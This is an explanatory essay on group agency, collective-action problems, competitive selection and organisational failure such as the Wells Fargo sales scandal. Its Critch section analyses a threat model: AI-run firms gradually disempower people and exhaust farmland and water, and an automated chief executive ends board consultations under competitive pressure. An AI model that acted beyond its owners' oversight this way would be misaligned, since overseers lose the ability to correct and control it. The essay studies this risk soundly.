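# Collective agency and its dangers: how markets and institutions turn individual incentives, greed and fear into collective harm, and how they might be governed as AI advances

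## What is a collective agent, and is a market one?

A collective agent is an organised group that can form its own goals and judgements and act on them. This capacity is called collective agency, and the usual examples of groups that have it are firms, courts, churches, universities and states. Much of what happens in economic life is instead an aggregate outcome, which results from many separate choices without any person or group deciding on it. When a share price collapses in an afternoon, for example, the collapse results from thousands of people's separate decisions to sell.

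Collective agents and aggregate outcomes can both do great harm. A company may keep selling a product that its managers know to be dangerous, and a market crash may ruin savers who took no reckless risks. A court can fine the company but has nobody to fine for the crash, so it matters which of the two caused the harm. Advanced AI is relevant to both, because competing companies build it and AI systems have begun to trade and set prices.

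### The conditions for agency

The most influential account of group agency comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who first ask what an agent is in general and then whether a group could be one. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs. It also has states that specify how things should be, which function as goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions.

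This definition doesn't require a brain or consciousness, so it covers robots and AI systems as well as corporations. List (2019) accepts in *Group Responsibility* that it even covers a thermostat, which registers the current temperature, has a target temperature and switches the heating accordingly. On this view, agency comes in degrees, and a thermostat has the least.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, puts more weight on flexibility, meaning that an agent must be able to pursue its goal by different means as circumstances change. Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, although it reliably turns towards the sun, because it lacks this flexibility. His example for groups is a crowd on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together and on purpose, but there is no answer to what the group would have done if the child had been on a crumbling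 cliff instead, because the crowd has no standing way of making plans. A corporation does have a standing way of making plans, which it keeps when its staff change.

The members of such a group must knowingly play their parts, but they need not like it. Pettit gives the example of a worker who joins a firm because the alternative is starvation. The worker has no real choice about joining, but still helps to sustain the firm and so to advance its goals.

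### Three directors and a recall

A group that acts on its judgements needs judgements that fit together, and taking votes does not guarantee them. Suppose that the three directors of a company, A, B and C, must decide whether to recall a product for repair. They agree on the test: recall it if it is dangerous and the fault can be fixed, and otherwise do not. (A dangerous product that nobody can fix would call for some other step, such as ending sales, which is not on the table.)

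| | It is dangerous | It can be fixed | Recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority views are inconsistent with one another: the product is dangerous, it can be fixed, and the company should leave it where it is. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. In a more extreme case that List describes, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if the defendant did the act, the contract forbade it and the contract was valid. Each of three judges thinks that two of these conditions are met and one is not, and each rejects a different one. A majority therefore accepts each condition, although all three judges think the defendant is not liable.

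A better voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent set of views that members might hold, weighs all members equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only members' views on that question. The board could vote on the two premises and derive the decision from them, but then it would recall the product although only A wanted that. If it voted only on the recall, it would not recall the product, and would have to reject one of its majority findings about it.

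Or the directors could follow Pettit's suggestion and vote on one question at a time, checking each result against the earlier ones. When they find a clash, they reopen the discussion and give up one of the votes involved. If nobody will change position, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve. Any consistent position the board reaches this way will contradict a majority of its members on at least one point. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) holds that groups with purposes end up imposing reason in this sense on the collective as a whole, rather than leaving it to each member separately.

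The board's procedure is a small example of an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes what people and organisations do. With the same opinions, the three directors would recall the product under one procedure and leave it on sale under another.

### Are group agents real?

List argues that social scientists cannot do without treating organised groups as agents. Economists explain what a firm does by supposing that it maximises expected profit given its beliefs about the market. Scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players, each with aims and with expectations about the other. If a science cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, that is a provisional reason to think the thing has the property, and List points out that the case for believing in gravity has the same form. Many people will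 still feel that talk of group agents is only a manner of speaking. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that ascribing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of ascribing it to the members, so that talk of what the working class is determined to do is really about most workers. List concedes that Quinton may well be right about a group as unorganised as a social class.

The argument depends on the word "cannot". Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the discursive dilemma but denies that it reveals any mind beyond those of the members. Moen appeals to parsimony, the principle that we should ascribe no more mentality than the explanation needs. Moen also argues that List and Pettit underrate two ways individuals can steer the result.

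One is control of the agenda. If director B sets the agenda and puts only the recall to a vote, it fails by two to one. If B instead puts the two premises to a vote and lets the decision follow from them, the recall passes. Either outcome can be read as what B wanted most. The other is strategic voting. Suppose the board votes on the premises and B cares above all about avoiding a recall. B can vote that the product is safe while believing it dangerous. Only A then votes that it is dangerous, so the recall fails.

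Moen also considers a case in which all three directors believe the product is dangerous, but B and C think it cannot be fixed and want at all costs to prevent a recall. Unsure how the others will vote, both deny the danger. The board then officially finds that the product is safe, though no director believes it. The directors' motives explain this finding, which would baffle anyone who treated the board as a single agent trying to form true beliefs.

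This seems right, and it is a good reason to be wary of board minutes. But Moen also concludes that when members vote strategically, the outcome depends on what they care about and not on the procedure. This holds only if B and C care about the same sort of thing. Suppose B wants to avoid the recall and C wants the board to accept that the fault can be fixed. If the board votes on the premises, B denies the danger and the recall fails. If it votes on the recall itself, C has a reason to vote in favour, since a recall implies that the fault can be fixed, and the recall passes.

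Pettit rejects the charge that group agents are fictions by answering Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group speaks through a borrowed voice, either one person's or the majority's. The group's mind would then be somebody else's. But the discursive dilemma shows that the majority's views are often too incoherent to guide anyone, so the members have to construct a position, which may not match the majority view on every point. If the group reliably acts on that position as circumstances change, it does what agents do, and Pettit thinks that calling it a fiction adds nothing. Pettit also observes that such a group can commit itself. A firm that breaks a stated intention can't claim, as a person can, to have misread its own mind, because its authorised statements determine what its intentions are. Creditors, customers and workers rely on this.

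The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Pettit says that the members remain ultimately in charge, so Moen's evidence of individual control fits his view. Moen doubts that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict what they do, but does not deny that it may be right to hold some of them responsible. They still disagree about whether, given a full account of the directors and their rules, saying what "the company wanted" would explain anything more. Outsiders hardly ever have such an account, so it is reasonable for them to treat a firm as an agent by default, and to examine its directors and rules when its conduct stops making sense.

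### Why a market usually fails the test

News reports describe what "the markets" expect or fear in much the same way as they describe what a company intends. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes the two. A company's belief is a corporate attitude, which the group itself holds and acts on. A market's expectation is an aggregate attitude, a summary of what many individuals think, which the group need not act on.

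Prices can be very good summaries of what traders believe. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, people trade bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins. Someone who thinks a win 60 per cent likely will pay up to 60 cents, so one can read a price of 60 cents as the market's degree of belief that the candidate will win. When Barack Obama seemed to do worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised debate of 2012, the price of a bet on Obama fell.

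These "beliefs" may be more coherent than the votes of the recall board. Suppose a bet that pays a dollar if an event happens costs 55 cents, and a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't costs 40. Anyone can buy both for 95 cents and be certain of a dollar, and as traders do so, the two prices move until they add up to a dollar. As List stresses, this coherence is a by-product. The traders want the five cents, and none of them needs the market as a whole to be coherent.

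So a market has something like representation, but it lacks goals. Combining the goals of the people in it may not supply them, because combined preferences can be circular. For example, three residents of a town might each rank what they want its economy to deliver.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheap goods | High wages | Clean air |
| Ben | High wages | Clean air | Cheap goods |
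| Cora | Clean air | Cheap goods | High wages |

Ana and Cora prefer cheap goods to high wages. Ana and Ben prefer high wages to clean air. Ben and Cora prefer clean air to cheap goods. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no fact about what the three want most as a group. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which two they start with. Clean air wins if they start with goods against wages, and cheap goods win if they start with wages against air.

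A board of directors can fall into the same circle, so the circle alone does not disqualify markets as collective agents. But a board has a chair, an agenda and a duty to reach one decision that it can reconcile with its earlier ones. In a market, nobody has the job of noticing that the results conflict, let alone of choosing between them.

The aims of buyers and sellers already explain how prices move in a market, and adding an aim of the market's own explains nothing further. Even Pettit, by Moen's account, regards talk of what the bond market thinks as metaphor. Markets are still hard to rule out completely on List's thin definition of an agent. If a thermostat barely qualifies, a market might too, because prices rise when goods are scarce and this brings buyers and sellers back into balance. The exceptions are cases where somebody has organised the market or part of it, such as the company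 that runs a stock exchange or a cartel whose members have set up a committee to fix their output. Both are collective agents.

### Harm without an agent

Harm can occur without anyone intending it or even being careless. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, in which pedestrians happen to converge in a way no one could have foreseen and people are injured, although neither the walkers nor the police did anything wrong. Markets produce less innocent versions because they create incentives, which are rewards for some choices and penalties for others. When an incentive does not reflect all the damage a choice does, there is an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who makes the choice. For example, a dye works saves money by emptying its waste into a river and its customers get cheaper cloth, but a fishing village downstream loses its catch, even though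 nobody wanted to kill the fish. One dye works cannot easily stop polluting alone if its rivals carry on, which makes this a collective-action problem.

Mistaken beliefs about other people can have a similar effect. List cites research on American campuses, where students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they themselves were, so a habit many privately disliked could persist. Traders also buy and sell partly on their beliefs about what other traders believe.

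A collective agent can be held responsible for the harm it causes, if the law allows it. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operator, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards throughout, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths, because the law required a guilty individual. List argues that in such cases the company itself should be able to bear responsibility, through fines or limits on its licence to operate. There is no equivalent remedy for the stampede or for a fall in prices, because neither is the act of a collective agent.

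The same difference affects what it means to align a system, which is to make its behaviour serve the goals of the people it ought to serve. If a firm's goals are wrong, its owners, directors or lawmakers can try to change them. Because a market has no goals, people can only change the incentives and institutions under which they trade, for instance by charging the dye works for what it puts in the river.

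## How do reasonable individual choices add up to harm?

A market has no goals of its own, but trading usually leaves people better off. Suppose one household has plenty of firewood and little food, and its neighbour has the reverse. Both gain by swapping, and they can keep swapping until no further exchange would help one without hurting the other. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient.

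According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market reaches an outcome of this kind across a whole economy, with no planner to arrange the swaps. The economist David Autor, in *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, lists four conditions for it:

- There are no external costs or benefits, so a deal affects only the people who make it.
- Nobody has market power. Everyone takes prices as given, and no one holds goods back to push a price up.
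- Trading itself uses up nothing.
- Everyone knows what they are buying, which rules out the house with a hidden leak in the roof.

Prices produce this result. If a basket of food costs two bundles of firewood, anyone who values another basket at more than two bundles will buy one, and anyone who values it at less will sell. If buyers want more food than sellers offer, the price rises until the two amounts match. Everyone then values one more basket at that price, so no two people can find a swap that both would want.

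An efficient outcome can still be unfair. Autor points out that the outcome would count as efficient even if one household began with everything and the other with nothing. The four conditions also never hold exactly, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), two lessons carry over to real markets. Prices pass on scattered information about what people want, which a central planner would struggle to collect. Self-interest also gives people a reason to be useful to strangers, which is why Adam Smith thought we could expect our dinner from the butcher and the baker without depending on their kindness.

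Autor concludes that anyone who wants to intervene in a market should first explain why its outcome is not the best available. External costs provide that explanation because they violate the first condition.

### Ten orchards and a blight

Ten firms grow apples in the same valley, and the wind spreads blight between their orchards. Treating its trees costs a firm, say, $3,000 a year and is worth $1,000 a year to each of the ten firms, including the one that pays. If all ten treat their trees, each receives $10,000 in benefits and pays $3,000, for a gain of $7,000. If none does, each gains nothing. If only one firm leaves its trees untreated, that firm gains $9,000, because it benefits from the other nine treatments and pays nothing.

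| Other firms that treat | Gain from treating | Gain from not treating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

In every row, a firm does better by 2 if it doesn't treat its trees. If *k* of the other nine firms treat, a firm that also treats gets *k* + 1 − 3, which is *k* − 2, and a firm that doesn't gets *k*. Not treating saves the firm 3 and loses it only the 1 that its own treatment would have brought it. All ten firms therefore leave their trees untreated and end with 0 each, when they could have had 7 each if all had treated. This happens even though no firm is mistaken about the blight or wishes its neighbours harm.

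A firm that skips treatment gains 2, and the other nine lose 1 each. No price makes the firm take account of that total loss of 9, so the market leaves a mutual gain unrealized. According to the theorem, no such gains should remain.

In principle, the other nine firms could pay the tenth anything between 2 and 9 to treat its trees, and everyone would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people will make such deals, whoever holds the legal rights, if bargaining costs nothing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bargaining is often extremely difficult and costly, especially among many parties with different interests. Each of the nine would also prefer the other eight to pay. The harm persists because two of Autor's conditions fail together. There is an external cost, and negotiating it away costs too much.

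The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a larger version in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use one, each earns $700, but the first farmer to switch the filter off earns $999 while the rest earn $699. Others follow. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, those 400 earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered. The farmers then make a pact to use filters, but one stays out and the process starts again. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries.

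Alexander's pact breaks down because it has no penalties and goes ahead without the farmer who refused to sign. The apple growers could do better with an enforceable contract that binds nobody until all ten have signed. Any grower who refused would then be choosing 0 over 7. If the contract needed a thousand signatures, though, one eccentric who refused to sign could block it.

Alexander's real-world example is the cod fishery off Canada's Atlantic coast, which collapsed after crews overfished it. A crew that held back would only have left more fish for its competitors. The collapse shows how badly voluntary restraint can fail, but some fishing communities have kept to limits they set themselves.

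### Selection without a change of mind

So far each grower has worked out what pays. Careless practice can also spread without anyone working this out, through competitive selection, in which careful firms lose customers or capital and careless ones take their place.

Suppose nine growers always treat their trees on principle and a tenth never does. The nine make 6 each and the tenth makes 9. At the end of each year the bank stops lending to one of the least profitable growers, who sells to a newcomer, and the newcomer copies whichever orchard earns most. In the second year eight growers treat and make 5 each, while the other two make 8 each. After nine sales nobody treats and every orchard makes 0, because all nine growers who treated have been replaced, though none of the original growers changed their mind about the blight.

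Selection can remove even a precaution that growers would choose because it pays for itself. A grower who skips treatment gains 2, saving the cost of 3 but losing 1 in protection. A bank that compares two orchards in the same valley sees a gap of 3, because both enjoy the same protection and only one has paid for it. If treatment cost only 0.5, every sensible grower would buy it, because it would bring them 1. But the buyers would still earn 0.5 less than a neighbour who did not buy, and a bank that lent only to the most profitable orchards would still drive them out.

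Competition is more likely to drive out careful growers when survival depends closely on profit. A grower who owns the land outright and makes a comfortable profit can afford to be careful for decades, but one who sells the same apples as everyone else at a price that barely covers costs cannot. Strong price competition is good for apple buyers, but it removes the profit margin that would let a careful grower stay in business.

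Customers could discourage harmful conduct by paying more for careful firms' goods, but they face a collective-action problem of their own. In Alexander's FAQ, a company has a million customers who each spend $100 a year on its widgets. It does something atrocious that earns it an extra $10 million. Its rival charges $150. A customer who switches pays $50 more and costs the company $100, which it will hardly notice. The boycott makes the company worse off only if more than 100,000 people join, and a customer who expects that many others to join can save $50 by staying.

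Alexander thinks the rarity of successful boycotts confirms this. But it is weak evidence, because many customers never hear of the offence, as Alexander found by asking people about one well-publicised case.

### Alexander's Moloch

Alexander's best-known essay on the subject, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. The poet Allen Ginsberg had blamed Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander borrows the name but stresses that no such agent exists.

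Alexander's essay describes one pattern in fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and cancer. People competing for one thing get a chance to do better by giving up something else they value. Those who take it displace those who don't. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, so nobody is ahead, and what they gave up is gone. Alexander imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time for art. As their numbers grow, a sect that gives up art to look for food outbreeds the others, until no rat makes art and food is scarce for all.

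One of Alexander's examples works differently from the orchards. In an imagined country, people must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody complies, even though they all hate it. If they all came to believe that the others were about to stop, each would gladly stop too, so a trustworthy announcement might be enough to end the practice. An announcement would not be enough for the growers, because a grower who is certain that the other nine will treat still gains 2 by not treating. The growers need penalties or rewards, such as a charge of more than 2 for skipping treatment.

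Alexander gives several reasons why competition has not already made life as bad as it could be. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that nobody has to compete hard. There are physical limits to what cruelty can achieve, since starved workers produce little. People also coordinate, through laws and customs that they enforce on one another. Finally, firms compete partly by pleasing people, so a coffee plantation that lets quality or wages fall too far will lose its buyers or its pickers.

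This last protection holds only while profit depends on it. If a pesticide harms coffee drinkers without their knowledge, or a machine replaces the pickers, the owner no longer has a commercial reason to look after the people affected. Alexander expects technology to keep loosening such restraints. It could also tighten some, for instance if cheap sensors let the growers see at once who had skipped treatment.

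*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay seems to assume completely selfish people, and suggests that making them 95 per cent selfish would mostly solve the problem. We can roughly check this with the orchard example. If a grower values other people's gains at 5 per cent of their own, the 9 that treatment brings the others counts as only 0.45. That is less than the 2 the grower loses on balance, so the trees stay untreated. For treatment to be worthwhile, the grower would have to value other people's gains at more than two-ninths of their own, or about 22 per cent.

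But if each treatment protected more than 40 other orchards equally well, a twentieth would be enough. A little kindness does the most good when a cheap precaution protects many people. It helps less against selection, because a kind grower still earns less than an unkind neighbour.

### Critch's processes that outlast their participants

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the idea more precise in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue to its end no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments. Critch adds that it may be easier to talk the whole group out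 of going than just one person.

Critch chooses not to treat the process as an agent, much as List declines to treat a market as one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, emphasizes that knowing the roles people play and the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, helps explain such a process more than knowing what particular firms may do. The orchards fit this description because anyone who buys one faces the same gap of 2 as the previous owner, and a grower who treats alone for a season loses money and has a reason to stop.

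Critch's main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Software companies develop an AI tool that can do the work of managers. Firms that adopt it make decisions faster and more cheaply, and the rest fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, in ways that their boards and regulators cannot follow. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can persuade a court that the firms are doing harm. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. (Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, is a closely related idea.)

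Critch then retells the story with changes. In one version, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, instead of losing firms to digital currencies as they did in the original. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which brings a process back on course when it strays, as a thermostat does with temperature. Correcting or closing one company would therefore not be enough, and changing the terms on which all of them compete might even be easier. Critch sees the same process when AI companies race to cut their safety standards.

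Critch wrote all the versions, so their shared ending is not evidence that real events would end the same way. One otherwise admiring review of Critch's post faults it for assuming that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that automates. Both would weaken the control loop.

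### Would careful owners be outcompeted?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Critch about the story. If a firm's owners have good values and its AI systems faithfully serve them, the firm can automate, trade and invest as readily as any other. Competition may determine how it produces, but its owners still decide what to do with the proceeds. Christiano therefore questioned why these owners would lose out to people who care only about growth.

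Spending money on good ends slows the growth of a fortune only a little. An owner might save 95 per cent of income when the average is 99 per cent. If fortunes grow at rates proportional to the share of income saved, this owner's share of the economy will have shrunk by about a third by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. (Christiano's rough figure was a half.) The owner will still be nearly seven thousand times richer than at the start, and keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of that. Christiano therefore thinks that badly aligned AI causes the harm in Critch's story, since a system that served its owners would not keep them content from day to day while leading them to ruin.

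Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can gradually weaken it. For example, an automated chief executive might at first consult its board regularly. But the meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the system to act without asking. As with treatment in the orchard problem, all the boards would prefer that every company kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind.

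Christiano and Critch are thinking of different burdens on a firm. Money that owners spend out of their profits does not raise the firm's prices, so it loses the firm no customers. But a check that delays every decision may lose it many, because a rival that can close a deal in a minute may take it from a careful firm that needs a day.

Christiano is right only if owners can quickly and easily confirm that their systems serve them. Property must also be secure, because an owner only slightly poorer than a rival could still lose everything if the rival can take it by force. And somebody must deal with external costs, which good alignment does not remove. Ten growers with perfectly loyal AI advisers would each learn that skipping treatment earns them 2 more. Christiano accepts that well-aligned systems would have coordination problems much like those people have now. But loyal advisers could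 help draft an agreement. Another participant in the exchange argued that a handful of governments have the power to impose one, and that honest advisers would warn them if human survival were at stake.

Critch has to assume that caution remains expensive, that those who exercise it quickly lose out in the market, and that the parties fail to reach an agreement even when they can see how that will hurt them. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because people who foresee their own ruin have a strong motive to agree. But fishing crews have kept overfishing after warnings that their fishery would collapse.

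Critch also suggested that the productive sectors of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its know-how with a Chinese one, when firms that give it away tend to lose out. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but it does not show that firms would bargain better than governments.

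Christiano's objection seems to refute the claim that competition alone must ruin owners whose AI serves them well, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that competition tends to remove caution where caution slows a firm down or mainly protects other people.

### When cooperation is likelier

Growers who deal with each other every year can base their decision to treat on what the others did the year before. Suppose each grower treats until someone skips a year, then never treats again. A grower who skips now gets 9 this year instead of 7, but 0 instead of 7 every year after that. If a dollar next year is worth *d* dollars to the grower today, treating every year is worth 7/(1 − *d*) and skipping is worth 9, so treating is better whenever *d* is more than two-ninths.

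Most growers are more patient than that, but one who is about to go bankrupt or sell the land may not be. If everyone knows which year will be the last, nobody has a reason to treat in that year. Growers then lose nothing by skipping the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

The threat also depends on growers seeing who has treated. If they discover a skipped treatment only after five years, the offender collects 9 a year until the punishment begins. Treating is then the better choice only if a grower values next year's dollar at 74 cents or more today, rather than 22. A rule this harsh would also let a single false accusation end cooperation for ever, so a workable agreement needs milder penalties and a way to check accusations.

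Having fewer participants helps, partly because ten growers can watch one another more easily than a thousand. Concentrated ownership also reduces the external cost. A firm that owned four of the ten orchards would treat all four without an agreement, because each treatment would cost it 3 and bring it 4. By contrast, each farm in Alexander's lake bears only a thousandth of the damage it does.

But with fewer firms, each tends to have more power over prices, so another of Autor's conditions fails. A few sellers who meet often and can see each other's prices are well placed to keep those prices high. The conditions that would help the growers control the blight would also help them charge more for apples.

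## Why do organisations do what few of their members would choose?

For more than a decade, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for, even though the bank had managers, inspectors, written rules and the power to dismiss people. These powers and checks ought to make it easier for a firm to prevent harm that its members dislike than it was for the ten apple growers, who had no manager to order them all to treat their trees. The case is unusually well documented because the bank's directors investigated it and the bank later admitted the facts to the US government.

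### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which brought in more than half of the company's revenue. From 1998 the division increasingly emphasised cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Managers set goals for the number of accounts and cards that staff sold, and generally raised them every year.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (2020), the bank admitted that thousands of employees had provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent. They forged signatures, opened accounts in customers' names and created PINs for debit cards that nobody had requested. Staff called this "gaming". Their division's top managers knew about it as early as 2002. An internal investigator called it a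 "growing plague" in 2004, and another wrote a year later that it was "spiraling out of control", but the bank kept its sales model.

A newspaper exposed the practice in Los Angeles in 2013, and in September 2016 the bank settled with the city attorney and two federal regulators. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules. The bank's independent directors, who did not work for it, then hired a law firm to investigate. The resulting report, Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), blames the sales goals and the pressure to meet them, as well as the people who cheated.

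Their best evidence is the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum, which fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012 as the goals became harder to meet. Allegations of cheating rose over much of the same period and peaked at the end of 2013. The bank then let the goals grow more slowly, and by 2016 customers were putting money into more than 95 per cent of new accounts.

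These figures cannot show that the goals alone were to blame, because the bank also began to police sales more closely in 2013. And the directors had an interest in blaming the managers below them. But the bank's own investigators had reached much the same view in 2004. Shared Assessments, an organisation for risk managers, quotes their finding that staff felt they could not meet the goals without gaming the system, and that they cheated for fear of losing their jobs.

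### Divided tasks

When a large organisation divides its work, it also divides what its people know. A banker who forged a signature knew about that account but not about the thousands of others. The departments that were supposed to control risk dealt with cases one at a time and missed the pattern. They also deferred to the heads of each business, whom the bank encouraged to "run it like you own it". Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, and her chief risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board, which learned that there had been 5,300 only through the settlements in 2016.

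Even people who see a problem may leave it for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose that several employees notice the fraud. Whoever reports it loses 1, through trouble with their manager, and each of them gains 10 if at least one person reports it. A sole witness will report it, because a net gain of 9 is better than nothing. If there are other witnesses, each would prefer one of the others to do it.

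Suppose also that the witnesses cannot confer and all behave alike. Reporting and silence must then be worth the same on average, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. Reporting always yields 9. Silence yields, on average, 10 multiplied by the chance that somebody else reports, so that chance must be 90 per cent. With two witnesses, each therefore reports 90 per cent of the time, and both stay silent only 1 per cent of the time. With ten witnesses, there must be a 10 per cent chance that the other nine all stay silent, so each stays silent about 77 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten stay silent is then nearly 8 per cent, so it is more likely that nobody reports with ten witnesses than with two.

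Divided knowledge explains the board's failure better than it explains the Community Bank's, because the division's leaders knew what was going on and had the power to lower the goals.

### Targets

Managers cannot watch everything their staff do, so they count something instead. This fails when staff can raise the count without doing the work it is meant to measure. A measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

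Imagine a banker who sees 20 customers a day, 6 of whom want a new product. A goal of 5 sales a day rewards good service. If the goal rises by 10 per cent a year, it passes 6 after two years, and from then on bankers can meet it only by inventing sales. If the branch replaces whoever sells least, it will get rid of its honest bankers first, much as the lender that favoured the most profitable orchards drove out the careful growers.

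Wells Fargo's staff also found ways round one obvious remedy, which is to add measures of quality, such as whether customers use their new accounts. They moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts, a practice they called "simulated funding". Some changed customers' contact details so that the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys.

Pressure from above was a bigger cause of the cheating than bonuses, and employees who had broken the rules blamed it most often. In the worst areas, Los Angeles and Arizona, some senior managers called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. One employee told the chief executive's office in 2013 that serving in the 1991 Gulf War had been less stressful than working at the bank, according to The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*. A fairer bonus formula would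 therefore have done little while staff still feared for their jobs. The bank eventually abolished product sales goals and based its incentives on customer service.

The division's leaders kept the goals because they worried that if they insisted on quality, staff would also sell fewer of the products that customers did use. They accepted bad accounts as a by-product of good sales. Much of the harm fell on customers, who paid fees they did not owe and in some cases ended up with worse credit ratings.

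### Rules that nobody answers for

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule, so that the people affected by the decision can't reach anyone who can change it. Suppose a passenger loses their seat because of an airline's policy. The passenger complains to the gate agent, who can't change the policy. The managers who can change it never meet the passenger, so they learn nothing from the complaint.

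The sales goals worked in much the same way. Branch managers enforced goals they had not set, and the people who set them had not told anyone to forge signatures. When the bank discovered a forgery, it dismissed the forger and kept the goal, and each dismissal seemed to settle the matter. John Stumpf, the chief executive, still believed that a few bad employees were causing the trouble. But some people could have been held accountable for the goals. In 2017 the board dismissed the officer mainly responsible for overseeing them.

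Voting can also hide responsibility. If the three directors' votes on the premises lead to a recall, two of them can truthfully say they opposed it.

Organisations still have good reasons to use rules. A clerk who can make exceptions can also take bribes or favour friends. The airline passenger needs someone who hears complaints about the rule and has the authority to change it.

### Limited liability

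Shareholders of a limited company can usually lose no more than the money they put in, even if the company owes far more than it can pay. Without this protection, few people would buy shares in a business they could not supervise, because they might lose their homes to a single lawsuit against it. But it also lets owners profit from risks that are bad for society as a whole.

Suppose a company's only assets are the $10 million its shareholders have invested. It is considering a project with a 90 per cent chance of earning $2 million and a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected gain is $1.8 million and the expected damage is $5 million, so on average the project destroys $3.2 million. But the shareholders can lose only their $10 million, so their expected loss is $1 million and they come out $0.8 million ahead on average, while the people harmed bear the rest of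 the damage. A bank that lends to the company can charge higher interest to cover the danger, but a family living next to its factory has no way to charge for the risk it bears.

The Wells Fargo scandal shows how penalties can miss the people who made the decisions. The company paid the $3 billion, so the cost in effect fell on its shareholders, most of whom had nothing to do with the sales goals. The board withheld or took back a little over $180 million from senior leaders, about 6 per cent of the $3 billion. Limited liability does little to explain the bank's conduct, since the bank could afford to pay for what it had done. It also does not protect employees who commit fraud themselves.

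### The price of a mouse

These explanations assume that the same people behave worse in some settings than in others. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments, including on markets. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Germany money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would otherwise have died, but the researchers bought and looked after any that participants chose to save.

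In Falk and Szech's experiment, some participants decided alone whether to take €10 or save a mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the sellers' price fell to about €5, as the environmental law blog Legal Planet noted in *On our reading list* (2013). Trading credit at a local shop, which raises no moral question, did not produce the same effect. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, perhaps because people who trade feel less responsible or think about the bargain instead of its consequences.

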